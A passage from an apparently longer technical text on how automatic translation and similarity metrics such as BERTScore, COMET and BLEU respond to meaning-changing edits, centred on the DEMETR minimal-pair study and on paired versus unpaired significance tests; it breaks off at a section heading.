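These results concern encoders from the period of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Many people still run BERTScore with those encoders, and recent tests show the same weakness. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changed only the numbers in financial sentences. BERTScore gave "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" a similarity of 0.97 to the same sentence with 20%. It also rated "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to an increase of 40% (0.976) than to one of 3.56% (0.964). The tokenizer splits "3.56" into three tokens but leaves "4" and "40" whole, so "3.56" has more tokens without a good match.

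For each sentence, Huang and colleagues checked whether the variant with the closest number outscored the one with the most distant number. It did in 92 percent of cases when they had shifted the numbers at random, and in 83 percent when they had used rules such as adding a decimal or changing the scale. When they compared number changes across different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based edits was 48 percent, about chance. That test is harsh because the rest of the sentence also affects the score. A version of BERT trained further on financial text did no better.

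*MedMeta* (2026) used BERTScore to score whole conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies. Language models wrote the conclusions from either the real evidence or a negated version of it. Average scores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 for the real evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 for the negated evidence. In four of the six model settings, the conclusions based on negated evidence scored slightly higher. The two kinds of conclusion differ by more than one small edit, but they resemble the texts that a user of the metric would have to tell apart.

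Encoders have improved since 2019. Current text embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, and their developers train them to place texts with related meanings close together. Tests of these models are relevant to whether better vectors would solve the problem, but they apply only partly to BERTScore because they compare whole texts rather than tokens.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its negation. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. The models did somewhat better on a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed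 a sentence closer to its partner than to its negation 77 percent of the time. For pairs rated as roughly equivalent, the negation was closer in just over half the cases.

In all these comparisons, the paraphrase changes many words and the negation only one or two. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that this makes embedding models look worse than they are. In his material, a typical reversal shared about 72 percent of its vocabulary with the original sentence, and a faithful restatement about 6 percent. When he compared those two groups, the models almost always scored the reversal as more similar to the original. Frias then built sets in which reversals and restatements had equal overlap with the original. On these sets, the two strongest of his nine model configurations ranked the restatement higher with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90, although the weakest were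 at chance. The sets have only ten pairs per cell, so these figures are imprecise.

The PE2rr results for BERTScore look similar. It detects errors when the competing candidates have similar wording, but not when their wording also varies. The better embeddings do represent negation, but differences in wording affect the score more, and wording varies in ordinary text. Frias also found that the best cutoff between "same meaning" and "different meaning" moved by a median of 0.26 on the cosine scale depending on the overlap, so no single threshold would work.

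Even when two edits overlap equally with the original sentence, a model can score the one that reverses its meaning higher. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants, in which funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

The largest recent test is *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), which extends *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025). *Sentence Smith* parses an English sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element of the graph, and generates a new sentence from the result. *ALEE* adds a translation of the original sentence into one of more than 275 languages and checks whether an embedding model places the translation closer to the original than to the altered sentence. Negation was the easiest of the four edits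 to detect. The other three were swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its antonym, and replacing a word with a more general term.

This doesn't contradict Cao's results, because ALEE compares an altered sentence's score only with the original's, never with that of a reworded sentence that means the same. A model therefore passes if "not" lowers the similarity at all. The generator also tends to rephrase the rest of the sentence, sometimes into near nonsense, which can also lower the similarity. Even so, no model was perfect. LaBSE, ranked second overall, averaged 88 percent accuracy, and the far larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 80 percent. Accuracy dropped by about 15 percent from single sentences to paragraphs, although the edit still changed only one sentence.

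## The DEMETR test of fourteen translation metrics

The studies described so far mostly tested a few metrics each, on different texts and with different edits, so it is hard to compare BERTScore with COMET, or the effect of lowercasing a sentence with the effect of changing a number. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested fourteen translation metrics on the same 35 perturbations. Its dataset has about 31,000 examples, all translated into English from one of ten languages.

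### Building the minimal pairs

Each example consists of a source sentence, a human reference translation, a machine translation, and a copy of the machine translation with one perturbation. Karpinska and colleagues took 100 sentences each from French, Italian, Spanish, German, Czech, Polish, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Half came from WMT's test sets and half from FLORES, another translation benchmark. They kept only sentences whose reference had 15 to 25 words.

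The researchers translated the sentences with Google Translate in May 2022 and read every result. If a translation contained a critical error, they corrected it, took one from another system, or picked a different sentence. They also checked the human translations, some of which were poor. One from WMT described Japan as the seventh largest island in the world, but the Japanese sentence was about Honshu.

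For most of the perturbations, a program found a suitable word and changed it, and a person then corrected the result. For edits that need more judgment, such as antonyms, people chose the replacement, sometimes from GPT-3's suggestions. They kept the errors plausible. For example, a wrong month is still between 1 and 12, and "from 1920 to 1930" never becomes "from 1940 to 1930". Otherwise, a metric could detect many errors just because the sentence is odd.

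Karpinska and colleagues sorted the perturbations by severity.

| Severity | Effect on the reader | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| minor | can still easily recover the meaning | lowercased sentence, misspelling, repeated word, two neighboring words swapped |
| major | misses a detail | "religious ceremonies" becomes "religious activities"; one word stays in Polish |
| critical | loses crucial information or gets false information | "1979" becomes "1997"; "Plants look their best" becomes "Power plants look their best" |
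| baseline | (serves as a control) | a full stop alone, an unrelated translation, shuffled words, the reference itself |

Each type of edit has one severity level, and nobody rated the individual examples. Some types have far fewer than 1,000 examples, because not every sentence contains a number or a gendered pronoun. The degrees of freedom in the paper's significance tests imply about 372 pairs for wrong numbers and 113 for wrong gender.

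### Accuracy of the fourteen metrics

Karpinska and colleagues report accuracy, counting a tie as a failure. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its baseline column excludes the control in which the reference replaces the translation.

| Metric | All | Minor | Major | Critical | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 98.92 | 99.44 | 97.51 | 98.74 | 100.00 |
| BERTScore | 98.11 | 98.50 | 96.22 | 98.11 | 100.00 |
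| BLEURT-20 | 98.06 | 97.98 | 95.63 | 98.78 | 100.00 |
| PRISM-QE | 97.63 | 99.21 | 95.68 | 96.70 | 97.40 |
| COMET | 94.83 | 93.46 | 92.96 | 96.24 | 100.00 |
| chrF2 | 88.80 | 83.68 | 92.21 | 91.27 | 100.00 |
| BARTScore | 88.16 | 79.48 | 89.68 | 95.11 | 100.00 |
| chrF | 87.54 | 81.23 | 90.89 | 91.13 | 100.00 |
| COMET-QE | 85.16 | 89.85 | 76.73 | 84.49 | 77.80 |
| CER | 81.88 | 80.20 | 83.59 | 80.37 | 99.15 |
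| BLEU | 78.70 | 72.49 | 83.43 | 80.29 | 100.00 |
| METEOR | 73.60 | 58.97 | 79.69 | 82.95 | 100.00 |
| TER | 69.39 | 59.13 | 77.93 | 72.57 | 99.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 66.58 | 47.10 | 80.99 | 76.91 | 99.90 |

PRISM is a translation model that scores how probable the candidate is as a paraphrase of the reference. Only PRISM-QE and COMET-QE work without a reference. The string-based metrics are BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-2, chrF and its variant chrF2, and CER and TER, which respectively count the character and word edits needed to match the reference.

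Karpinska and colleagues call the performance of the string-based metrics "alarmingly bad", partly because the test counts ties as failures. BLEU got only 65.4 percent of the antonym pairs right. If the machine translation has "medicine" where the reference has "medication", the word already doesn't match, so replacing it with its antonym may leave BLEU unchanged. A second reference would probably have prevented some of these ties. METEOR treats words with the same stem as matches, so it often gives "administration" and "administrate" the same score, and it got only 29.3 percent of such pairs right. Counting a tie as a failure is fair because the metric missed the error, but it is a different kind of failure from scoring the worse text higher.

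DEMETR is easy in one respect, which weakens BERTScore's 98 percent as evidence that it detects changes in meaning. The original and its altered copy have nearly the same wording, and the metric compares both with an independent human translation. In Hanna and Bojar's tests, BERTScore rarely got such pairs wrong, but it fell to about chance when the competing translations also differed in style. DEMETR has no pairs of that kind. It also has no edits that replace a word with a good synonym, so a metric that lowered its score for any change would get close to 100 percent.

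This may also be why BERTScore beats COMET here, although Karpinska and colleagues cite an extensive earlier comparison in which COMET was the best metric of its time. When an edit replaces a word that matched the reference well, BERTScore almost has to fall, because it averages over the matches. COMET passes its comparison through a trained network, so a small edit may leave the score unchanged or even raise it.

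### Which errors each metric misses

Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, argue that results averaged over large test sets show little about a metric's strengths and weaknesses. The averages above have the same limitation, so the next table separates edits that change a sentence's meaning but leave it well formed from edits that damage its grammar or wording.

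| Edit | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | COMET | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentence still well formed* | | | | | |
| wrong number | 89.0 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 80.4 | 53.2 |
| wrong gender pronoun | 84.1 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 61.9 |
| statement becomes a question | 97.4 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 64.5 |
| antonym | 65.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
| negation | 91.3 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 83.7 |
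| different name | 90.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 85.4 |
| *Sentence no longer well formed* | | | | | |
| neighboring words swapped | 72.9 | 98.6 | 78.6 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| main verb missing | 61.7 | 96.5 | 85.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| "her announced" for "she announced" | 68.5 | 99.7 | 73.8 | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| wrong word ending | 63.3 | 96.3 | 72.9 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| last word repeated | 93.2 | 97.5 | 78.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

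BARTScore and COMET-QE have the lowest overall accuracy of the learned metrics, but for opposite reasons. COMET-QE nearly always detects broken grammar but often misses changes of meaning, and it does no better than guessing on wrong numbers. BARTScore almost always detects changes of meaning but misses a fifth or more of the grammatical errors. BARTScore's pattern is better for measuring meaning, but DEMETR's overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts a missed grammatical error the same as a missed wrong number.

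BARTScore's results probably depend on the direction of scoring. They look as if the metric took the candidate as input and scored the reference, since BART can produce the right reference from "her announced" about as easily as from "she announced", but cannot recover a name missing from the candidate.

Karpinska and colleagues find COMET-QE's behavior hard to explain. Most of it fits the earlier explanation that a reference-free metric relies heavily on the candidate's own vector and therefore on fluency. But removing a translation's final punctuation mark raised its COMET-QE score in 88 percent of cases, which doesn't fit because this change is unlikely to make a sentence more fluent.

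The gender test also puts COMET-QE at a slight disadvantage because it doesn't use a reference. Italian, Spanish and Japanese often leave out the pronoun, so the source sentence may not show whether "he" or "she" is right, whereas a reference does. This can't be the main cause of COMET-QE's errors, though, because PRISM-QE also uses only the source, and it got 97.3 percent of the gender pairs and 99.5 percent of the number pairs right. PRISM-QE uses a translation model to estimate how probable the candidate is given the source. A wrong number is improbable when the source contains the right one, so PRISM-QE can detect the error without a reference.

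### The sensitivity ratio

Accuracy records only whether a score fell. To measure how far it fell, Karpinska and colleagues compare each drop with the drop for an empty candidate:

z = [S(original) − S(perturbed)] / [S(original) − S(empty)]

S is the metric's score. A z of 0 means the edit left the score unchanged, and a z of 1 means it lowered the score as much as deleting the whole translation would. DEMETR averages z over all examples of a perturbation.

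As an invented example, suppose BERTScore gives a translation 0.950, the same translation in lowercase 0.910, a copy with a wrong number 0.945, and an empty candidate 0.830. The empty candidate scores 0.120 lower than the original translation. Lowercasing lowers the score by 0.040, and dividing that by 0.120 gives a ratio of 0.33. The wrong number lowers it by 0.005, for a ratio of 0.04.

DEMETR divides so that it can compare metrics with different scales. If we replace S with aS + c, where a is positive, c cancels in both differences and a cancels in the division. BERTScore's optional rescaling has this form, so it doesn't change z. Other transformations do change z. BARTScore, for example, would have different ratios if it reported probabilities rather than their logarithms.

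Averaging ratios can give a few sentences a lot of influence. If an edit lowers the score by 0.01 in each of two sentences, and an empty candidate lowers it by 0.10 in one and 0.02 in the other, the ratios are 0.10 and 0.50 and their mean is 0.30. Dividing the total drop from the edits by the total drop from the empty candidates gives 0.02/0.12, or 0.17. Karpinska and colleagues call the ratio a reasonable but rough estimate.

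For BERTScore, these are some of the ratios they report:

| Edit | Severity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| whole sentence in lowercase | minor | 0.33 |
| tokenized sentence (punctuation set apart by spaces) | minor | 0.26 |
| wrong verb aspect ("is being unable" for "has been unable") | major | 0.099 |
| wrong gender pronoun | critical | 0.067 |
| wrong number | critical | 0.044 |

The order is the reverse of the severity classes. Lowercasing a sentence reduces the score 7.5 times as much as getting a number wrong. If an empty candidate reduces the score by about the same amount everywhere, a system that gets seven numbers wrong loses less (7 × 0.044 = 0.31) than a system that lowercases a single sentence.

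Karpinska and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but BERTScore does penalize some serious errors heavily. Some of its largest drops are for the unrelated and shuffled sentences, which are the worst translations in the set. After those two, it reacts most strongly to a word left in the source language. Karpinska and colleagues attribute this to BERTScore's use of a multilingual model, but the version they tested used RoBERTa-large, which was trained on English text. The more likely reason is that RoBERTa splits a word like the Polish "produkowane" into fragments that match nothing in the reference. A good multilingual encoder might reduce the penalty by placing "produkowane" close to "manufactured".

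### Changed case

The tests of lowercasing, empty candidates, shuffled words and references all act as controls, but they control for different things.

Lowercasing comes closest to changing form alone. It keeps the same words in the same order, and a reader rarely loses any meaning. Case can distinguish words such as "Polish" and "polish", but context makes "the polish air force" clear. A drop in score must therefore come almost entirely from the change in form, which makes lowercasing a useful baseline for other edits. A metric that measures meaning should penalize a wrong number more than missing capitals.

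The test can't show whether the drop is a mistake, since a metric meant to cover fluency should lower its score somewhat for missing capitals. The result also comes from only one encoder, the case-sensitive RoBERTa-large.

Another DEMETR edit tokenizes the sentence, putting spaces between words and punctuation. This changes even less for a reader than lowercasing does, but it still lowers the score by 0.26. RoBERTa has different tokens for a comma with and without a space before it, so a barely visible change can alter several of the encoder's inputs. DEMETR also has an edit that lowercases only the first word, which is a better match for other one-word edits, such as a wrong number.

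### An empty candidate

The empty candidate sets the ratio's lower reference point. It is also a basic check, because any usable metric should score a real translation above an empty one. Karpinska and colleagues confirmed that all fourteen metrics did so in close to 100 percent of cases.

Most of the metrics don't accept an empty text, so Karpinska and colleagues used a single full stop as the candidate instead. Most of the references end in a full stop, so in BERTScore the candidate's only token has a good match and precision may be quite high. Recall is poor because every other word of the reference has to match a punctuation mark. The F1 score is therefore higher than the candidate deserves, which makes the denominator smaller and every BERTScore ratio larger. The ratio of 0.33 for lowercase means that lowercasing the translation reduced the score by about a third as much as replacing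 it with a full stop.

COMET's problem is different. It was trained on ratings of real translations, which probably included few or no isolated full stops, so its score for one may not be sensible. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns that truly empty candidates can also make the metric unreliable.

These problems hardly affect comparisons within a single metric. In BERTScore, the ratios for lowercasing and wrong numbers have the same kind of denominator, so a different baseline would change both by a similar factor, and one would still be several times the other. Comparisons between metrics are less reliable. If an edit has a ratio of 0.10 in BERTScore and 0.05 in COMET, the reason may be that COMET scores full stops lower.

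A full stop doesn't always get the lowest score either. For the learned metrics other than COMET-QE, the ratios for unrelated and shuffled sentences range from 0.44 to 2.20. A ratio of 2.20 means that the unrelated or shuffled sentence lowered the score more than twice as much as a full stop did.

### Shuffled words and unrelated sentences

Shuffling keeps all the words but changes their order. One of DEMETR's shuffled sentences begins "Pets urine in of and acid were both died melamine found". A metric that only counted single words would give it the same score as the original, so a lower score is evidence that the metric responds to word order. Shuffling both damages the meaning and makes the word order unnatural, so the test cannot show which of the two lowered the score.

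The test is also too easy to separate good metrics from bad ones. Even BLEU gets these pairs right, because shuffling breaks up the longer word sequences that it counts. Swapping two neighboring words is more informative, with BLEU getting 72.9 percent of pairs right and BERTScore 98.6 percent. But this too is mostly a test of form, since a reader can easily understand "goods imported this into country". Testing whether a metric captures how word order affects meaning requires pairs like the one about flights between New York and Florida, in which both orders are grammatical.

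DEMETR's unrelated translations are grammatical English sentences about something else. In one example, a sentence about the last game of the All Blacks replaces one about imported goods. This perturbation complements shuffling, which keeps the right words but destroys the grammar.

COMET-QE reacts strongly to shuffled words, but it scored the correct translation above the unrelated one in only 55.6 percent of cases. Karpinska and colleagues found accuracy near chance in all ten languages. A metric that ignored the source would get about 50 percent, because both sentences are fluent. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 55.6 percent is probably a little better than guessing. COMET-QE seems to use the source a little, but it often fails to distinguish a translation from an unrelated sentence. This is the clearest case in DEMETR of a metric that rewards form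 over meaning, and a test with shuffled words alone would have missed it.

PRISM-QE also works without a reference, yet it averaged 97.4 percent on the baseline perturbations, so the missing reference alone does not explain COMET-QE's result. Karpinska and colleagues point out that COMET-QE was trained on MQM ratings, in which annotators mark errors much like those in DEMETR. Real translation systems seldom produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, so COMET-QE may have seen few examples of such sentences rated as bad.

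### The reference as candidate

The last control replaces the machine translation with the reference, which should raise the score. Karpinska and colleagues use the resulting score as an upper limit because some learned metrics have no fixed maximum.

BERTScore can't fail this test because each token is identical to its counterpart, so every cosine is 1, as are precision, recall and F1. BLEU also reaches its maximum. COMET has no such guarantee, but the difference between the candidate and reference vectors is zero, which should usually go with a high rating in training. For all three, the control tests whether the metric detects an identical text, not whether it identifies a good translation, since an equally good human translation with different wording would score lower.

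The control tests something different for a reference-free metric. COMET-QE doesn't take the reference as input, so it can't detect that the human translation is a copy of it. It just scores a human and a machine translation of the same source, and it scored the human one higher in only about 44 percent of cases.

It's unclear which translation a metric should prefer here, so this result may not be another failure. Karpinska and colleagues had corrected or replaced the poor machine translations, and no one rated the remaining ones against the human versions. If the two were equally good on average, a fair metric would choose the human version about half the time. Machine translations tend to follow the source more literally, and a metric that compares the candidate with the source might reward that. The WMT25 results described earlier include language pairs in which human raters scored several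 machine translations above the reference. The 44 percent is therefore a mild preference for machine output, and we can't treat it as an accuracy score.

### Are small drops for critical errors a defect?

Karpinska and colleagues conclude that all the metrics are poor at separating minor errors from critical ones. Across the learned metrics, the ratio is between 0.0038 and 0.07 for a wrong number and between 0.032 and 0.12 for an added word that changes the meaning. The ratio is between 0.086 and 0.72 for repeating the last word four times, which is a minor error.

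One objection is that the edits differ in size. Lowercasing affects every capitalized word, and it changes six words in DEMETR's example, a sentence about U.S. citizens in the Middle East. If that sentence had the average ratio of 0.33, each changed word would account for 0.055, not much more than the 0.044 for a wrong number. Most sentences have fewer capitalized words. With three changed words, each would account for 0.11, two and a half times as much as the wrong number. The comparison between repeated and added words has the same weakness, because a word repeated four times adds more than one token.

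The size of an edit only partly explains the drop in score. Leaving a single word untranslated lowers BERTScore more than lowercasing the entire sentence does, and so at least seven times as much as getting a single number wrong. The wrong number is the worse mistake, because an English reader who sees "produkowane" knows that something is missing but has no reason to suspect an error on seeing 1997 instead of 1979. COMET-QE's results show a similar pattern. Swapping two neighboring words has a ratio of 0.41, while replacing a name or negating the sentence has a ratio of 0.16, although these edits are about equally small. The drop seems to depend more on how strange the new text looks than on how much false information it contains.

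Another objection is that the researchers chose the severity classes themselves, and human raters might disagree with them. Suppose an annotator used Unbabel's MQM weights of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. If the annotator marked each of the six lowercased words as a separate minor error, the sentence would lose 6 points. That is worse than a wrong number marked as a major error, but not as bad as one marked as critical. If the annotator instead marked the missing capitals as one minor error, the wrong number would be worse in either case. Human ratings may therefore not support the severity classes for every sentence, but it is hard to find a way of marking the errors that would make the lowercasing 7.5 times as bad as the wrong number.

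Without human ratings of the same edits, DEMETR can't show which of the two drops is wrong. Huang and Baldwin found that BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tend to penalize damaged translations more than people do, so perhaps 0.044 is a reasonable deduction for one wrong number in a twenty-word sentence and 0.33 is far too much for missing capitals. This matters little for ranking translations, since the order is wrong either way if the score is supposed to represent meaning.

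The harm done by a small drop in score depends on the comparison. BERTScore lowered its score for 98.9 percent of the wrong numbers, and a small, reliable drop is enough to tell which of two otherwise identical translations has the right number. But developers usually compare translations that also differ in wording. In the invented example above, the wrong number lowered the score by 0.005, while in the earlier example of five good synonyms, harmless rewording lowered it by 0.038. A translation with the wrong number could easily outscore a correct one that used different words. For such comparisons, Karpinska and colleagues are right to call the small drop a defect, because BERTScore detects the error but gives it too little weight.

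COMET's difficulty with numbers is more basic, because it does not reliably score a correct translation above one with a wrong number. In about a fifth of the pairs, it scored the translation with the wrong number at least as high.

*ACES* (2022), a larger challenge set with 68 kinds of translation problems, recommends that metrics give more weight to the source and less to surface overlap with the reference. DEMETR's results support giving less weight to overlap, but they are mixed on giving more to the source. PRISM-QE uses the source well, but COMET-QE, which relies on the source instead of a reference, misses nearly half of the wrong numbers.

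### How far the results apply

All of DEMETR's translations are in English, which has few word endings. Languages with more cases and genders allow more kinds of grammatical error, and BERTScore usually uses a different encoder for them. The English ratios may not carry over to other languages, since English was the exception among the four languages in Jwalapuram's results on full stops. DEMETR's sentences come mostly from news and informational texts, and each has only one reference.

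The examples are also single sentences, which Karpinska and colleagues kept to a similar length so that they would be comparable across languages. A wrong number should lower BERTScore or BARTScore less in a whole paragraph, but DEMETR doesn't show how much less. It also can't include errors that appear only across sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence.

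The COMET and COMET-QE models in the test date from 2021, and Unbabel has since replaced them with COMET-22 and COMETKiwi, so the exact figures don't describe the newer models. The problem with unrelated sentences may remain, though, since COMETKiwi-22 ranked below a metric with no access to the source text at WMT25. The BERTScore results are less dated, because many people still run it with RoBERTa-large. The minimal pairs work with any metric, and a 2026 study of translations from Classical Chinese builds on DEMETR.

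## How to test whether a score change is real

The accuracy figures and sensitivity ratios in DEMETR depend on which sentences Karpinska and colleagues picked. A metric such as BERTScore gives the same sentences the same scores every time, but a different 1,000 sentences would produce a somewhat different average drop in score after an edit. A significance test assesses whether the choice of sentences alone could explain the drop. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the edit leaves the average score unchanged. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

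An appendix to DEMETR reports such a test for each of the 14 metrics on each of the 35 perturbations. Karpinska and colleagues make little use of these results, citing them to confirm that every metric distinguishes a real translation from an empty one and, in their sensitivity analysis, to note that a score difference was not significant. The test they chose does not account for the pairing of the sentences, which leads to some strange results.

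### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test compares the averages of two separate groups, such as the blood pressure of patients who took a drug and of other patients who didn't. In DEMETR, one group contains a metric's scores for the original translations and the other its scores for the edited copies. With n scores in each group, means x̄ and ȳ, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the statistic is

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

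The null hypothesis is that the two means are equal in the whole population of sentences, and the alternative is that they differ in either direction. The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how much the difference between the means would vary from one sample of sentences to another. With groups this large, p is below 0.05 when t is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96.

The exact p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which Welch's method estimates from the data. For groups of equal size the estimate is

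df = (n − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴)

With 1,000 scores per group, the test has 1,998 degrees of freedom if both groups vary equally and 999 if one doesn't vary at all. The second case occurs in DEMETR when the candidate is the reference itself, because BERTScore then always gives 1.

The table shows t for the control edits, with accuracy in parentheses. Every p-value is below 0.001 except the one for BARTScore on lowercased first words, which is 0.032.

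| Edit | BERTScore | COMET | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| first word lowercased | 8.48 (99.2%) | 3.96 (96.3%) | 2.14 (89.2%) |
| whole sentence lowercased | 25.36 (99.3%) | 16.13 (98.1%) | 7.04 (93.6%) |
| words shuffled | 134.81 (100%) | 111.85 (100%) | 65.65 (100%) |
| full stop in place of an empty candidate | 103.38 (100%) | 153.74 (100%) | 142.38 (100%) |

Replacing the translation with the reference should raise the score and make t negative. The t value was −61.70 for BERTScore and −25.94 for COMET, and BARTScore's scores also rose significantly.

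These differences are significant, as expected, but dividing each t value by √(n/2), which is 22.4 for 1,000 pairs, shows how large they are. The result is Cohen's d, the average drop in standard deviations. Lowercasing a sentence lowers BERTScore by 1.13 standard deviations, while adding a word that changes the meaning, as in "Power plants look their best", lowers it by only 0.43. The same two changes lower COMET by 0.72 and 0.41. The sensitivity ratio also showed that BERTScore was more sensitive to lowercasing than to errors of meaning, but that ratio, unlike Cohen's d, depended on how the metric scores a full stop.

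### Why the test misses real drops

METEOR's score fell in 85.4 percent of the pairs in which the edited copy repeats the last word, but Welch's test gave t = 0.44 and p = 0.662, which would normally mean no evidence of an effect. ROUGE-2's score fell in 99.7 percent of the same pairs, and the test gave p = 0.092.

A sign test, which only counts how many scores fell, gives a very different answer. If the edit had no effect, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, so we would expect 500 drops in 1,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of √1000/2 = 15.8. METEOR's score dropped in 854 pairs, so z = (854 − 500)/15.8 = 22.4. This calculation counts every tie as a rise, which makes an effect harder to detect, but 854 drops are still too many to explain by chance.

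Welch's test misses the drop because scores vary far more between translations than between a translation and its edited copy. One translation might score 0.80 and its copy 0.798, while another scores 0.60 and its copy 0.598. The edit lowers the score by 0.002 both times, but the test counts the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 as noise that could hide so small a drop.

A paired test removes this noise by working with the drop within each pair, D = X − Y, where X is the original's score and Y the copy's. If both groups have standard deviation σ and the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the variance of the drops is

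Var(D) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Welch's test effectively assumes that ρ is 0. The two statistics are therefore

t unpaired = D̄ / (σ√(2/n))

t paired = D̄ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n))

where D̄ is the average drop. The paired statistic is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). Suppose that the average drop is 0.002, the standard deviation 0.05, the correlation 0.99 and the number of pairs 1,000. The unpaired standard error is 0.05 × √(2/1000) = 0.00224, so t is 0.9 and p is about 0.37. The paired standard error is a tenth of that, so t is 8.9 and p is far below 0.001. The data are the same in both cases.

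A correlation of 0.99 is realistic, and METEOR's must be even higher. Its t of 0.44 corresponds to an average drop of only 0.02 standard deviations. If the drops were roughly normally distributed, 85.4 percent of them could be positive only if the correlation were above 0.999. Such a high correlation is plausible when the two texts differ by one repeated word.

The same problem affects the learned metrics. For eight edits to wording, grammar, punctuation or spacing, BARTScore fell in 63 to 79 percent of pairs, but Welch's p ranged from 0.11 to 0.54. COMET's result for wrong numbers is more worrying because those errors matter more. COMET responds to them, though not reliably. Its score fell in 80.4 percent of about 372 pairs, which gives a sign-test z of 11.7, but its p of 0.463 wrongly suggests that it ignores numbers altogether.

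Welch's test would be appropriate for checking whether a group of translations with the error scores noticeably lower than a separate group without it. For COMET and wrong numbers, the difference would not be noticeable. Wrong numbers lowered COMET's score by about 0.05 standard deviations, so if scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen correct translation would outscore a randomly chosen one with a wrong number only about 51.5 percent of the time. This comparison is relevant to how useful the metric is, but it doesn't tell us whether the edit changed the score.

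### Significant but nearly useless

Conversely, COMET-QE's accuracy on unrelated translations was only 55.6 percent, even though Welch's test gave t = 3.26 and p = 0.001. Someone who looked only at p-values would wrongly conclude that COMET-QE detects unrelated sentences and that METEOR doesn't respond to repeated words.

A sign test gives a z of 3.5, so both tests indicate that COMET-QE's tendency to score the correct translation higher probably isn't due to chance. But a small p-value doesn't show that an effect is large or reliable. With the same accuracy of 55.6 percent, z would be 1.1 for 100 pairs and 11.2 for 10,000, although the metric would be equally poor at the task in both cases.

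A confidence interval avoids this confusion because it shows both the size of the effect and its uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for COMET-QE's accuracy runs from about 52.5 to 58.7 percent. The whole interval is above 50 percent, but even its upper end is too low for the metric to be useful for this purpose.

### Tests for paired scores

Several tests use the pairing, and they differ in how much they take from the size of each drop. Suppose six sentences have drops of 4, 1, −2, 30, 3 and 5 thousandths, where the negative number means that the edited copy scored higher. (Real studies need far more sentences, but with six we can check the arithmetic by hand.) These are the one-sided p-values, which count only evidence that the edit lowered the score:

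| Test | What it uses | p |
|---|---|---|
| sign test | direction of each change | 0.109 |
| paired t-test | mean and standard deviation of the drops | 0.10 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | direction and rank of each change | 0.047 |
| permutation test of the mean | direction and size of each change | 0.047 |

Five of the six scores fell. The sign test treats this like five or more heads in six coin tosses, which has a probability of 7/64. The test makes few assumptions, but it counts a drop of 30 the same as a drop of 1.

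The paired t-test divides the mean drop by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the drops. Here the mean is 6.8 and s is 11.6, so t = 1.44 with five degrees of freedom. The drop of 30 weakens the result because it increases the standard deviation more than the mean. With 1,000 pairs, a single large drop matters less, and the paired t-test is a reasonable default for testing the average unless a few drops are enormous.

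The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The only negative change, −2, is the second smallest, so the sum is 2. If the edit had no effect and changes were symmetric around zero, all 64 combinations of plus and minus signs would be equally likely. Only three give a sum of 2 or less, so p is 3/64. The drop of 30 gets the top rank, as would a drop of 6 or 600 in its place.

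A permutation test applies the same reasoning to the mean drop. Swapping the two scores in a pair reverses the sign of its drop. If the edit has no effect, the swapped pair is as likely as the original. The researcher computes the mean for every combination of swaps, or for several thousand random combinations if there are many pairs, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed mean. Scores must be swapped only within pairs, because shuffling them all together would discard the pairing and create the same weakness as in Welch's test.

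Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for almost any summary of the data. A program draws 1,000 whole pairs, not individual scores, at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and computes the average drop. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. The same procedure works for accuracy and for the sensitivity ratio, which has no simple formula for its interval.

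All these tests assume that the pairs are independent. Ten sentences from one article, or ten edits of one sentence, give less information than ten unrelated pairs. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole articles or sentences together with all their edited copies. A later study of translations from Classical Chinese uses mixed-effects models, which handle such groups by estimating how much they differ.

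DEMETR applies many of its edits to the same sentences, which would allow a more useful test than any in its appendix. To find out whether a metric penalizes changes in form more than changes in meaning, we can take each sentence that contains a number and subtract the score drop caused by a wrong number from the drop caused by lowercasing. A paired test on these differences would show whether lowercasing lowers the score more. Separate p-values for the two edits can't show this, even if only one is significant, because the difference between the drops may still be due to chance.

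### Running many tests

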